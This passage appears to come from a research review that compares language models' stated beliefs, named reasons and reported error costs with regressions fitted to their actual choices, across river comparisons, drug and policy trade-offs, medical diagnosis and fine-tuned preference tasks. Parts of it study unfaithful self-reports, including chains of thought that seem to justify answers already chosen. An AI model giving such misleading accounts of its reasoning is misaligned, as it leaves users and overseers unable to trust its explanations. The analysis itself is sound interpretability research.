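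Agreement fell short of the nearly 100% expected if the models had simply recalled two numbers and compared them. The researchers read a sample of the chains of thought to find out why. In many, the model seemed to settle on an answer before recalling any figures and then produce figures to justify it. Other researchers look for this pattern by probing a model's internal activations. Some chains of thought contained different numbers from those the model had given when asked directly, and others relied on heuristic arguments.

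For example, when asked directly for the lengths of two rivers, Qwen3-32B gave 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka, which implies that the Krka is shorter. When asked which was shorter, it wrote in its chain of thought that the Krka might be around 70 km long and the Breg around 30 km. It added that the Krka is famous for its waterfalls and that longer rivers can have more such features. It then answered, correctly, that the Breg was shorter. The actual lengths are 49 km for the Breg and 73 km for the Krka. The answer contradicts the lengths the model gave separately but agrees with those in its chain of thought.

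The study therefore doesn't show that models misreport their reasons. Qwen3-32B never said that it would decide by comparing 120 with 76. The researchers supplied that rationale because a careful person would use those beliefs that way. A choice that contradicts the numbers shows that the model didn't apply them, or that it recalled different ones at the time. Testing its stated reasoning would require asking why it chose the Breg and checking whether that reason predicted its answers about other rivers.

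### Newer and larger models

Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer are small by the standards of 2026, and the effect of size within this study suggests that its results may not hold for the largest current models. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, fitted a similar regression to OLMo-2 models at successive stages of their training. Its inputs were the true values and how often each name occurred in the training text, with an intercept to capture the effect of order. When comparing countries by area, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters kept favouring one position throughout training, while those with 13 and 32 billion eventually learned to answer according to the actual areas. But when the fully trained 32-billion-parameter model compared universities by student numbers, it picked whichever came first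 in 37% of pairs.

Order effects also persist in some newer commercial models. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two names for people. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the name listed first 82% of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini each did so 51% of the time. Order may matter more for these choices than for questions about rivers because they have no right answer.

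*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) found that models' ratings agreed well with their choices. Attia and Chudziak asked seven production models, including Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, how strongly Japanese and South Korean political parties emphasised various issues. The models rated each party separately on a four-level scale and, in other prompts, named the party that emphasised an issue most. The two answers agreed in 86% of 80 cases, counting ties as agreement, but only 22% of the ratings matched the levels that human coders had found in the parties' manifestos. A model's stated beliefs can thus predict its choices even when most of those beliefs are wrong. The ratings were no better than the direct comparisons at identifying the right party. Attia and Chudziak suggest that a model can learn a river's length from text and then fail to use it, whereas texts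 seldom give a number for how strongly a party emphasises an issue.

When they extracted the chosen party from ordinary prose instead of a labelled final line, measured agreement fell from 86% to 58%. Lehmann and colleagues told their models to reply with a name only, which should have made extraction errors less common.

Some models' choices can't be predicted from any single set of numbers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that the city choices of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B fit one consistent population ranking, but four of the seven models tested seem to mix several. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in some of its rankings and 41st in the most common one. If an analyst asked that model for Denver's population, the answer would fit some of its choices and contradict others.

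None of these newer studies repeats the direct comparison between a surrogate and a model's own numbers. Attia and Chudziak collected stated values but didn't fit a surrogate. Chan and colleagues and Blumer and colleagues fitted regressions but didn't ask the models for values.

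## Choosing between two options: fitted weights against the named deciding attribute

In the river and city study, the researchers worked out what the models' stated facts implied, without asking for reasons. Freedman and Toni instead asked a model to choose between two options and name the attribute that had mattered most. They then checked whether a regression fitted to the model's earlier choices identified the same attribute.

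Freedman and Toni take the term "superficial beliefs" in their title from philosophy. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel argues that whether someone believes something depends on their actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, not on deeper facts about how they work. Freedman and Toni borrow the emphasis on behaviour and ask whether a model's choices follow a stable pattern of priorities, and whether the model can report those priorities.

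### Trade-offs without a right answer

Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high. In one set of questions, the options were drugs described by their efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to pick the one that would most improve a patient's outcome over five years. The other two sets were about public policies and software. Freedman and Toni kept the goals vague so that no answer would be obviously correct. They also used only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute.

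For each subject they wrote 400 problems for fitting the regression and 100 for testing it. Every problem had four prompt variants, which listed the attributes in two orders and swapped the labels A and B. The model answered each variant three times, giving 1,200 test responses. Each response was a single line such as "B. Safety.", with no explanation.

The target models were GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, two small OpenAI models, and the open-weight Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. Each ran in a thinking and a non-thinking setting. The OpenAI models used low reasoning effort for the thinking setting and minimal effort for the non-thinking one. Ministral's two settings used differently trained versions of the model, so a difference between them may have causes other than thinking.

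### Reading the deciding attribute off the weights

Freedman and Toni fitted a separate logistic regression for each model, setting and subject:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄

Here p is the probability that the model chooses A. Low counts as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1, and each d is A's level minus B's, so it ranges from −2 to 2. Multiplying an attribute's weight by its difference gives its contribution to the choice. The weights in this example are invented, with an intercept of 0.1:

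| Attribute | Option A | Option B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | +1 | 1.4 | +1.4 |
| Adherence | medium | low | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Safety | low | high | −2 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| Durability | low | medium | −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

The contributions and the intercept add up to −0.5, so p is 0.38 and the regression predicts B. The *revealed driver* is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted option, here safety. Efficacy has a larger weight, but the drugs differ by two levels of safety and only one of efficacy.

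The attribute the model names is the *named driver*. If the model replies "B. Safety.", the regression has predicted its choice, and the named driver matches the regression's driver. If it replies "B. Durability.", only the choice matches. A reply of "A. Efficacy." counts as a mismatch on both, even though efficacy is the strongest reason for choosing A according to the regression's weights.

### How predictable the choices were

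The regressions predicted 80.4% of the held-out choices. Freedman and Toni compared them with two rules that need no fitting. One adds up the differences between the options on all four attributes, weighted equally, and was right 69.2% of the time. The other counts how many attributes favour each option, ignoring by how much, and was right 63.4% of the time. Assuming that higher ratings are better is therefore enough to predict many of the choices, but fitting the weights improves accuracy by 11 to 17 percentage points.

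Two alternative surrogates were hardly any more accurate. One gave two-level differences their own weights and reached 80.5%. The other was essentially a lookup table of every combination of differences and reached 80.6%. A more flexible formula using the same four differences could therefore add little accuracy.

The remaining errors may be mostly noise. Freedman and Toni report that pairs drawn from a model's twelve answers to the same problem favoured the same option 73.3% of the time. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate a noise ceiling, the highest accuracy any predictor could reach, from such a figure. If someone picks their preferred option with probability p each time, two independent choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and the ceiling is p. Here 2p(1 − p) is 0.267, so p is 0.84. The regressions' 80.4% would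 then be 89% of the way from chance (50%) to the ceiling.

This estimate assumes that p is the same for every problem. If a model instead always repeated itself on 46.6% of the problems and chose at random on the rest, its answers would still agree 73.3% of the time, but no predictor that gave one answer per problem could be right more often than that. Any variation in p between problems puts the ceiling below 84%.

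Another assumption makes the estimate too low. The twelve answers come from four variants of the prompt, and the calculation treats every difference between variants as noise. Some of these differences may come from a preference for one label, which the regression's intercept can partly predict.

A hotel experiment suggests this could matter a lot. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked language models to recommend one of five invented hotels. They put 108 of these choices to eleven models five times each, without changing the prompt. Eight of the models, including all the Claude and Gemini models, gave the same recommendation every time. The other three, all small open-weight models, gave their most common answer 81% to 93% of the time. Freedman and Toni used other models and closer trade-offs, so their models' answers may vary more, but some of the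 disagreement in their study probably comes from the labels and the order of the attributes.

The average also doesn't show how models differ. In an additional test on hospital cybersecurity plans, with six attributes instead of four, Freedman and Toni give separate figures for two models run without thinking. For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 90%, and the regression predicted 84.7% of its choices. For Qwen3-14B, the ceiling is about 92%, and the regression predicted 89.0%.

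The people in Kovalenko and colleagues' study were about as inconsistent as the models. The 142 participants chose between the same 91 pairs of lotteries twice, two weeks apart, and changed their answers 29% of the time. The best formula predicted 74% of their choices in the second session.

### How often the named driver matched

The named and revealed drivers were the same in 61.0% of responses. The table averages the results over the three subjects.

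| Target model | Choice predicted, non-thinking | Choice predicted, thinking | Drivers match, non-thinking | Drivers match, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

In all three subjects, thinking brought the deciding attribute named by GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B closer to the one revealed by their choices. However, it made those models' choices slightly harder to predict on average. Ministral's thinking version did worse on both measures.

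The 61.0% match rate isn't directly comparable with the regressions' 80.4% accuracy, because it partly reflects the regressions' own errors. Suppose a model always names an attribute on which its chosen option is better. When the regression predicts the wrong option, the revealed driver favours the option the model rejected, so it can't be the attribute the model named. Under this assumption, the match rate could not have exceeded 80.4%, and among the choices the regressions predicted correctly it would be 61.0 / 80.4, or 76%.

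This still doesn't show how much information the models have about their own choices, because a random guess would often match too. Freedman and Toni don't report a chance level, but their design allows a rough estimate. If the three ratings were equally common and independent, then given how often the counting rule was right, the chosen option was better on only one attribute in about 43% of cases, on two in 46% and on three in 11%. Picking at random from the attributes on which the chosen option was better would identify the revealed driver in about 70% of cases (43 + 46/2 + 11/3).

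On average, the models did only a little better than random naming of this kind, but they varied widely. The same division gives 91% for GPT-5-mini with thinking and 58% for GPT-5-nano without thinking. GPT-5-nano was either systematically naming weaker reasons for its choices or naming attributes on which the chosen option was no better.

Freedman and Toni also made two versions of the drug questions that replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named the irrelevant attribute in 0.2% to 0.3% of responses, and it was the revealed driver in 1.1% to 1.6%. So the models were not naming attributes arbitrarily, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, since anyone asked to guess why a model chose a drug would also ignore these attributes.

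### Close calls and clear leaders

A mismatch matters less when the two largest contributions are close. If safety contributes 1.8 to a choice and durability 1.7, a model that names durability is hardly wrong. Freedman and Toni therefore measured the gap between the largest and second-largest contributions to the option that the model actually chose. Because they used the chosen option instead of the predicted one, a wrong prediction no longer automatically caused a mismatch. The named driver differed from the revealed one 42.0% of the time in the quarter of responses with the smallest gaps, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the largest gaps.

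Many of the mismatches therefore come from near-ties, where asking for a single most important attribute makes little sense. Part of the fall comes from the measure itself, though, because when the chosen option is better on only one attribute, the gap tends to be large and there is only one sensible attribute to name. The 42.0% is also not far from the 50% expected if a model picked at random between two good reasons.

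The regression can also be wrong. For the three main subjects, the regression and the lookup table predicted the choices almost equally well but identified different drivers in about 7% of cases. At least one of them must be wrong in those cases, and the choices give little indication of which.

### Removing one attribute or the other

Changing the input is the best way to find out which driver mattered more. Freedman and Toni did this in three settings where the models answered without thinking: GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policies and Ministral-3-14B on software. They found 314 responses in which the named driver differed from the revealed driver for the chosen option. For each response, they removed the named driver and the revealed driver from the prompt, one at a time, and asked the model again. In another version, they kept the attribute but set it to medium for both options.

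| Change to the prompt | Choice changed when applied to the revealed driver | Choice changed when applied to the named driver |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute removed | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Attribute set to medium for both | 59.6% | 30.6% |

When the two accounts disagreed, the regression was more often right about which attribute had the greater effect. This is stronger evidence than its accuracy on held-out choices.

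The named attributes may still have influenced the choice. In the worked example, removing safety raises the probability of choosing A from 0.38 to 0.79, while removing durability raises it to 0.55. Either change makes A the more likely choice, but removing safety will switch the choice more often. A model that named durability would have given a real reason for its choice, though not the main one.

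It is harder to say how much the named attributes influenced the choices, because some choices would have changed anyway. Freedman and Toni don't report how often choices changed when they repeated these prompts unchanged. Across all four prompt variants in the study, two answers to the same problem differed 26.7% of the time. If the rate was similar here, most of the 30.6% and 36.0% could be ordinary variation. The difference between the two columns is more reliable, since this variation affects both.

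### Scores for every attribute

Naming a single attribute gives very little information, so Freedman and Toni also had the same model score how decisive each attribute was, in a new conversation. They inferred a choice from the signed total of the scores and took the highest-scoring attribute on which the options differed as the driver. They call this the score-based judge.

The driver implied by the scores matched the regression's in 61.3% of cases, almost the same rate as for the directly named attribute. The choice implied by the scores matched the regression's predicted choice in 76.7% of cases. That figure includes agreement with wrong predictions, so it is not directly comparable with the 80.4% of the model's actual choices that the regressions predicted correctly.

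The scores' accuracy in predicting actual choices could therefore be much lower or higher than 76.7%. The scores and the regressions disagreed in 23.3% of cases, and in each case exactly one of them was right. If the regressions were right every time they disagreed, the scores predicted only 80.4 − 23.3 = 57.1% of the choices. If the scores were right in all 19.6% of cases that the regressions got wrong, they predicted 96.3%, although noise makes that implausible.

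The figures are clear enough to show which method predicts better in only some settings. For GPT-5-nano without thinking, on software, the regression predicted 86.5% of the choices, and the scores agreed with the regression 52.2% of the time. The scores therefore can't have predicted more than about 66% of the choices, even if they were right every time the regression was wrong.

The scores were more consistent than the choices they were meant to explain. Two sets of scores for the same problem implied the same choice 83.8% of the time, while two direct choices matched 73.3% of the time. One reason may be that some models partly scored how important an attribute is in general, rather than how much it affected the particular choice. In three of the eight settings, including GPT-5-mini without thinking, models gave positive scores in about 88% of cases to attributes on which the two options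 were equal, even though such attributes can't have decided the choice. The formula ignores these attributes, but scoring general importance may also have distorted the scores for the others.

### The untested prediction

Freedman and Toni never used the named attribute to predict a choice. The model names it after choosing, in the same line, so predicting that choice from it would be circular. For a proper test, an analyst could count how often the model named each attribute in its 4,800 training responses, use those shares as stated weights, and predict the choices in the 100 test problems. The result would show whether the stated weights lose the fitted weights' advantage over equal weights. Equal weights already predict 69.2% of choices and the fitted weights 80.4%, so even rather inaccurate reports might predict almost as well as the regression.

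Baig and colleagues made such a tally in their hotel study, though they used it to compare weights, not to predict choices. The models they tested explained each recommendation in one or two sentences. The researchers counted how often each attribute appeared in these explanations and compared this with its measured effect on the choice. They could isolate that effect because they had varied the hotels' attributes at random. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.59 to 0.85.

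The stated reasons and the measured influence differed mainly on the weaker cues. Whether the hotel belonged to a chain appeared in 55% of one model's reasons but accounted for only 2.0% of the total measured influence across the models. A hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% but appeared in no more than 0.7% of any model's reasons. Ignoring position would make little difference to predictions for most of the models, because it barely affected their choices. It would be a serious omission for Gemini 2.0 Flash, because being listed first raised a hotel's chance of selection by about 26 percentage points.

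## Medical diagnosis: fitted error costs against reported error costs

The drug and hotel studies measured how closely stated weights agreed with fitted ones, but not which predicted the models' choices better. Yamin and colleagues tested this for medical diagnosis, using error costs instead of attribute weights: how much worse it is to miss an illness than to raise a false alarm, and how bad it is to delay a diagnosis. They estimated these costs from each model's decisions, asked the model to report them, and counted how many decisions each set of costs matched.

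The target models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each judged whether adults had structural heart disease or diabetes, whether children had a fever, and whether crying infants had colic. The heart and diabetes cases came from hospital records and a large health survey, and the fever and colic cases came from probability tables that a paediatric expert drew up. Each case was a short description, for example of a male hospital patient aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same models and datasets, used 200 cases from each dataset and presented each case to the models five times.

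In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model for the probability that the patient was ill, for a decision, and for the relative costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral. For the decision, the model was asked to state on the first line whether it could decide, and on the second what it would decide if it had to. A "no" on the first line counted as deferring. The researchers asked for the costs once for the illness in general and once for each patient.

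### The expected-cost rule

Each action has an expected cost, which depends on the probability of illness, p:

- diagnosing the illness costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out costs p × the cost of a miss
- deferring has a fixed cost, whether or not the patient is ill

The rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If deferring isn't an option, diagnosing has a lower expected cost than ruling out whenever p is above 1 / (1 + r), where r is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, trace this threshold to a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer on medical decisions.

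As in the earlier loan example, the reported and fitted ratios can imply opposite decisions. For a hypothetical patient with a 20% probability of illness, a reported ratio of 10 (threshold 9%) implies diagnosing the illness, while a fitted ratio of 2 (threshold 33%) implies ruling it out.

Deferral can change both answers. Suppose that the model reports deferring to be as costly as a false alarm, while its decisions fit a cost only a tenth as large:

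| Costs, with a false alarm as 1 | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported: miss 10, deferral 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Diagnose |
| Fitted: miss 2, deferral 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Defer |

Deferring has the lowest expected cost for every patient whose probability of illness is between 5% and 90% under the fitted costs, but for no patient under the reported costs. If a missed illness costs r times as much as a false alarm, deferring is never the best choice when it costs more than r / (1 + r) false alarms, which is 0.91 when r is 10. A modest error in the reported cost of deferral can therefore produce wrong predictions for most patients.

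### Estimating costs from decisions

No model follows such a rule perfectly, so the researchers assumed that cheaper actions are more likely, but not certain. Their formula is the multinomial logit, an extension of logistic regression to three or more options, which economists often use to study consumers' choices:

probability of an action = exp(−expected cost / β) / (sum of the same term for all three actions)

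This is also called a softmax. The number β measures how random the choices are. For the patient in the table, the fitted costs with β = 1 give a 45% chance of deferring, 33% of ruling out and 22% of diagnosing. If every cost were ten times as large, the ratios between the costs would be the same, but the model would choose the action with the lowest expected cost more often, and the chance of deferring would be 95%.

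If β were also ten times as large, however, the probabilities would return to 45%, 33% and 22%, because the formula contains only the cost divided by β. The same decisions could therefore come from a model with high costs and erratic choices or from one with low costs and steady choices. Yamin and colleagues set β to 1, searched for the costs that made the observed decisions most probable, and interpreted only the ratios between them.

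Those ratios depend on where the decisions switch. Suppose a model rules illness out below a probability of 10%, defers between 10% and 70%, and diagnoses above 70%. At 70%, deferring must cost the same as diagnosing, which is 0.3 of a false alarm. At 10%, deferring must cost the same as ruling out, which is 0.1 of a miss. A miss therefore costs three times as much as a false alarm. A model that always defers has no switching points, so we can infer that it assigns deferring a low cost, but almost nothing about how it weighs misses against false alarms.

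Both predictions use the probability that the model stated, and they differ only in whether the error costs are fitted or reported. The surrogate therefore combines fitted costs with a reported belief. A surrogate that did not use anything the model said about the patient would have to predict decisions from the patient's age, symptoms and test results.

### How many decisions the costs matched

The table gives the share of decisions that matched the cheapest action, averaged over the four illnesses.

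| Target model | Costs reported in general | Costs reported case by case | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The fitted costs predicted every model's decisions better than the reported costs did, though for Llama they beat the case-by-case reports by less than one point. Showing a model the patient before asking about costs made the reports more accurate for Llama and GPT-5 Minimal, less accurate for DeepSeek-R1 and no different for GPT-5 High. All four models tended to report a higher cost of misses relative to false alarms than their decisions implied, and both versions of GPT-5 also overstated the cost of deferring.

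Picking one of the three actions at random would match a third of the decisions. Predictions based on the error costs that GPT-5 Minimal reported matched fewer, so those costs must have been systematically wrong. The results for individual illnesses suggest that the problem was with deferral.

### Models that nearly always deferred

Yamin and colleagues note that some models almost always deferred under the basic prompt. GPT-5 Minimal's decisions about diabetes were probably an example. Its fitted costs matched 98.6% of them and its reported costs matched none, which would happen if the model almost always deferred and its reported costs never favoured deferring. The companion study supports this reading. It found that knowing GPT-5 Minimal's action did not improve predictions of which patients had diabetes beyond what its stated probability already allowed, as expected if the action hardly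 varied and so would add little information.

In such a case the fitted costs amount to the prediction "always defer". Yamin and colleagues don't report the majority baseline, so it isn't clear how much of the 82.2% or 73.1% comes from weighing costs against probabilities. Leaving out diabetes, where the fitted costs had their highest scores, gives a rough idea:

| Target model, without diabetes | Costs reported in general | Costs reported case by case | Fitted costs |
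|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 32.3% | 37.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 High | 64.0% | 65.2% | 72.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.0% | 66.5% | 56.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.7% | 40.1% | 66.4% |

The fitted costs still predict decisions much better than the reported costs for GPT-5 Minimal and DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-5 High, their lead shrinks from about 17 points to 8 or 9, and for Llama, both kinds of report now predict better than the fitted costs. Llama's case-by-case reports do better than its fitted costs for heart disease (68.0% against 49.5%), colic and fever, and worse only for diabetes.

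The comparison was also unfair to the models' reports about deferral, because the two prompts asked about different things. The decision prompt asked whether the model *could* decide. The cost prompt described a clinical decision support system and asked what the costs "should be", with deferral meaning a referral for further testing. A doctor might recommend a system that doesn't order needless tests, and still say that one sentence about a patient isn't enough to decide on. Those answers are consistent, but this comparison would count them as a mismatch. A test of self-knowledge would have to ask what costs the model's own decisions imply. The forced answers on the second line would also allow a fairer test, since they depend only on how the model weighs misses against false alarms.

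### Fitting and scoring on the same cases

The formulas fit and score the costs on the same cases, so the percentages for fitted costs do not measure fidelity on held-out decisions. This probably inflates the percentages only slightly, because fitting three numbers to 200 or more decisions leaves little room for overfitting.

In a few cases, the reported costs matched more decisions than the fitted costs did, which is surprising because the fitting procedure could have chosen the same costs. For example, the costs that Llama reported for colic in general matched 66.0% of its decisions, against 60.3% for the fitted costs. This can happen because the procedure selects the costs that make the whole set of decisions most probable, and these may not be the costs whose lowest-cost action matches most often. A surrogate of the same type fitted to maximise matches would have done at least as well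 as the general reports, so Llama's reports were better than the surrogate that Yamin and colleagues fitted, but not better than the best one possible.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher result. Each model answered sixteen questions about every case, including one that asked for a probability and thirteen that asked for a decision. Smolin and Wilder assumed that all sixteen answers depended on a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They used about four fifths of the cases to develop formulas linking this number to each answer, and tested the formulas on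 the held-out remainder.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of held-out cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The stated probability alone accounted for more than 90% of this advantage over guessing in the best models, but much less in the weak ones. A stated probability combined with a fitted threshold can therefore predict a strong model's decisions in new cases. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly found that models' decisions about accepting contracts were approximately rational given their stated chances of success. The results for older models in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* are less encouraging, as the next test shows. None of this work asked models to report costs, so among these studies only the medical one compares fitted costs with reported costs.

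### How much depends on the stated probabilities

Fitted costs are only as meaningful as the probabilities used to fit them, so Yamin and colleagues tested how much the results changed when the probabilities did. Adding random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the fitted ratios of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm by no more than 2.5%. Averaging five stated probabilities for each patient changed the ratios by less than 2%. Asking for the probability in a prompt that also specified the costs of errors had a larger effect, typically moving the ratio by about 0.6 for Llama and by 0.1 to 0.2 for the other models.

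Random errors are the easy case because they mostly cancel out. Suppose instead that a model consistently states twice the probability it acts on. It weighs a miss 6 times as heavily as a false alarm, and accurately reports this. It should then diagnose whenever the probability it acts on is above 1/7, or 14%. An analyst who sees only the stated probabilities would put the threshold at 29%, which implies a ratio of 2.5. This fitted ratio predicts the decisions correctly because it compensates for the error in the stated probabilities. The reported ratio doesn't, so it looks exaggerated even though it is accurate, just as the models' reports looked exaggerated in the experiment.

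Nobody can observe the probability a model acts on, but the companion study tests whether it could be the stated one. If the stated probability includes everything the model took into account, patients the model diagnoses as ill should be no more likely to be ill than undiagnosed patients with the same stated probability. If they are more likely to be ill, the model must have used information in its decision that the stated probability left out.

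One statistical test detected such extra information in all sixteen combinations of model and illness. In a second test, adding the model's action clearly improved predictions of who was ill in only half of them. Adding the action reduced the squared error of the predictions most for heart disease, by an average of 16%, and for Llama, by an average of 15%, compared with 5% for GPT-5 High. Llama's stated probabilities also changed more than the other models' when the prompt mentioned how the researchers would score them. This may be why neither its fitted nor its reported costs matched its decisions well.

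Some of the gap between fitted and reported costs may therefore come from inaccurate reports of probability. This doesn't matter for prediction, because the fitted costs still match more decisions than the reported ones. But it means the gap can't measure how badly a model misjudges its own priorities.

### Supplying probabilities and costs in the prompt

Yamin and colleagues also told the models the probability of illness before asking for a decision. In one version, this was the probability the model itself had stated in another conversation, so it added no evidence about the patient. Even so, the models deferred less, and refitted costs matched all of GPT-5 High's decisions and 94.5% of DeepSeek-R1's. These two models behaved almost exactly as if they were applying fixed cut-offs to the probability they were given. For GPT-5 Minimal's decisions about diabetes, the match rate fell from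 98.6% to 72.0%, presumably because the model no longer deferred almost every time.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that stating a probability changes the preferences behind a model's choices. But their prompts also differed in the sample answer that each ended with to show the format. The sample in the basic prompt said that the model could not decide, while the sample in prompts that supplied a probability or a set of costs said that it could. Models may have followed the sample, which would partly explain why they deferred under the basic prompt and why they deferred less under the others. Following the sample would also have favoured the fitted costs in the main comparison, because a surrogate fitted to the decisions picks up a habit induced by the prompt, while a model asked about costs in a separate conversation cannot account for it.

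The researchers used these changes to test whether fitted costs could predict the effect of an intervention. They chose several sets of target costs and calculated how much a model's total cost would fall if it adopted them and kept its stated probabilities. Total cost was judged by the patients' true conditions. They then put the target costs in the prompt and measured the actual reduction. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56, so the predictions accounted for about 31% of the variation.

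Most of the errors arose because the models didn't fully adopt the costs they were given. The fitted ratios moved away from the target in a quarter of settings for GPT-5 Minimal and an eighth for GPT-5 High, and even more often for DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the target costs with costs fitted to the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.91. A cost formula can therefore describe the models' behaviour after the change, but this one couldn't have forecast it, because fitting the costs requires the new decisions.

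The researchers forecast the benefit of giving a model the true probability by assuming that its costs would stay the same. The forecast failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual benefits. Refitting the costs raised the correlation to 0.75. The new prompt had changed the fitted costs, mainly by raising the apparent cost of deferral, so costs estimated under one prompt may not predict decisions under another.

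### Newer models and specified costs

Analysts could avoid relying on a model's unreliable reports by telling it which error costs to use, if the model follows them. Liu and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in two sizes each, using the records of 768 women. The models rated each woman's risk of diabetes as high or low, under eleven cost ratios and three phrasings. Raising the cost of a miss from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should produce more "high" ratings, and raising the cost of a false alarm by the same amount should produce more "low" ones. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing responded correctly in both directions and kept the ratios in the right order. More often, the models reacted to the larger number in the same way, whichever error it referred to.

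A fitted ratio of error costs matches newer models' decisions much more closely. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1,248 short descriptions of emergency triage cases, with each model at three levels of reasoning. The models stated the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, said whether to send the patient to hospital. When the models could not defer, a single fitted ratio generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions. These figures again come from the cases used for fitting. They also include prompts with error costs as lopsided as 100 to 1, where predicting the same answer every time may have done nearly as well.

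When the prompt specified a cost ratio, GPT-5.4 followed it closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models also followed it closely when they reasoned first, but barely responded to it otherwise. The Claude models adjusted their decisions in the right direction but not far enough, especially at extreme ratios. An analyst who predicted the Claude models' decisions from the specified costs would therefore expect larger changes than occur, and would need some past decisions to correct for this.

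Such a correction can carry over to new wordings. Smolin and Wilder expressed the same trade-offs in three ways: as a probability above which to act, as costs of errors and as the payoffs of a bet. They fitted a formula to decisions under two of these wordings, then used it with the threshold implied by the instructions to predict decisions under the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the weaker ones. These weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the instructions described a bet.

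## Self-knowledge tests: a model's reports against outside predictors

In the drug and diagnosis studies, researchers inferred a model's priorities from its decisions, so any error in that inference could look like a lack of self-knowledge. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025) reduced this problem by choosing the priorities in advance and training models to act on them.

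A model that reports accurately on itself may have *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs can't get, or it may be giving an answer that any outsider with the same evidence could have worked out. Nisbett and Wilson's standard for people, that a report must beat an informed outsider's guess, applies here too. Researchers have compared language models' reports with predictions from several kinds of outsider, and the results depend heavily on what the outsider sees.

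### Weights chosen in advance

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, training them further on choices made by 100 imaginary agents. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos, and Thor between two refrigerators. Each kind of option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. An agent picked whichever option had the higher weighted sum. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so no one could guess his preferences from common sense.

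The models saw 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all, but never the weights. They then made 50 new choices on each agent's behalf, and the researchers estimated the weights the models had learned by fitting logistic regressions to these new choices. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers obtained the stated weights by presenting more choices in separate conversations and asking the model only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They averaged its answers to ten prompts per agent. These conversations didn't include the model's earlier choices, so it couldn't infer its preferences from them. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original models, which had never seen the agents' choices, were asked the same questions, their answers were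 almost unrelated to the learned weights. The fine-tuned models must therefore have drawn on something they had learned about the agents, not on general ideas about what people like.

The researchers then trained the models to report their weights. They showed them the intended weights for half of the agents, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with the halves swapped. They used the intended weights as the correct answers because, with the learned weights, the models might have improved merely by learning how their choices tended to drift back towards common sense. After training, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

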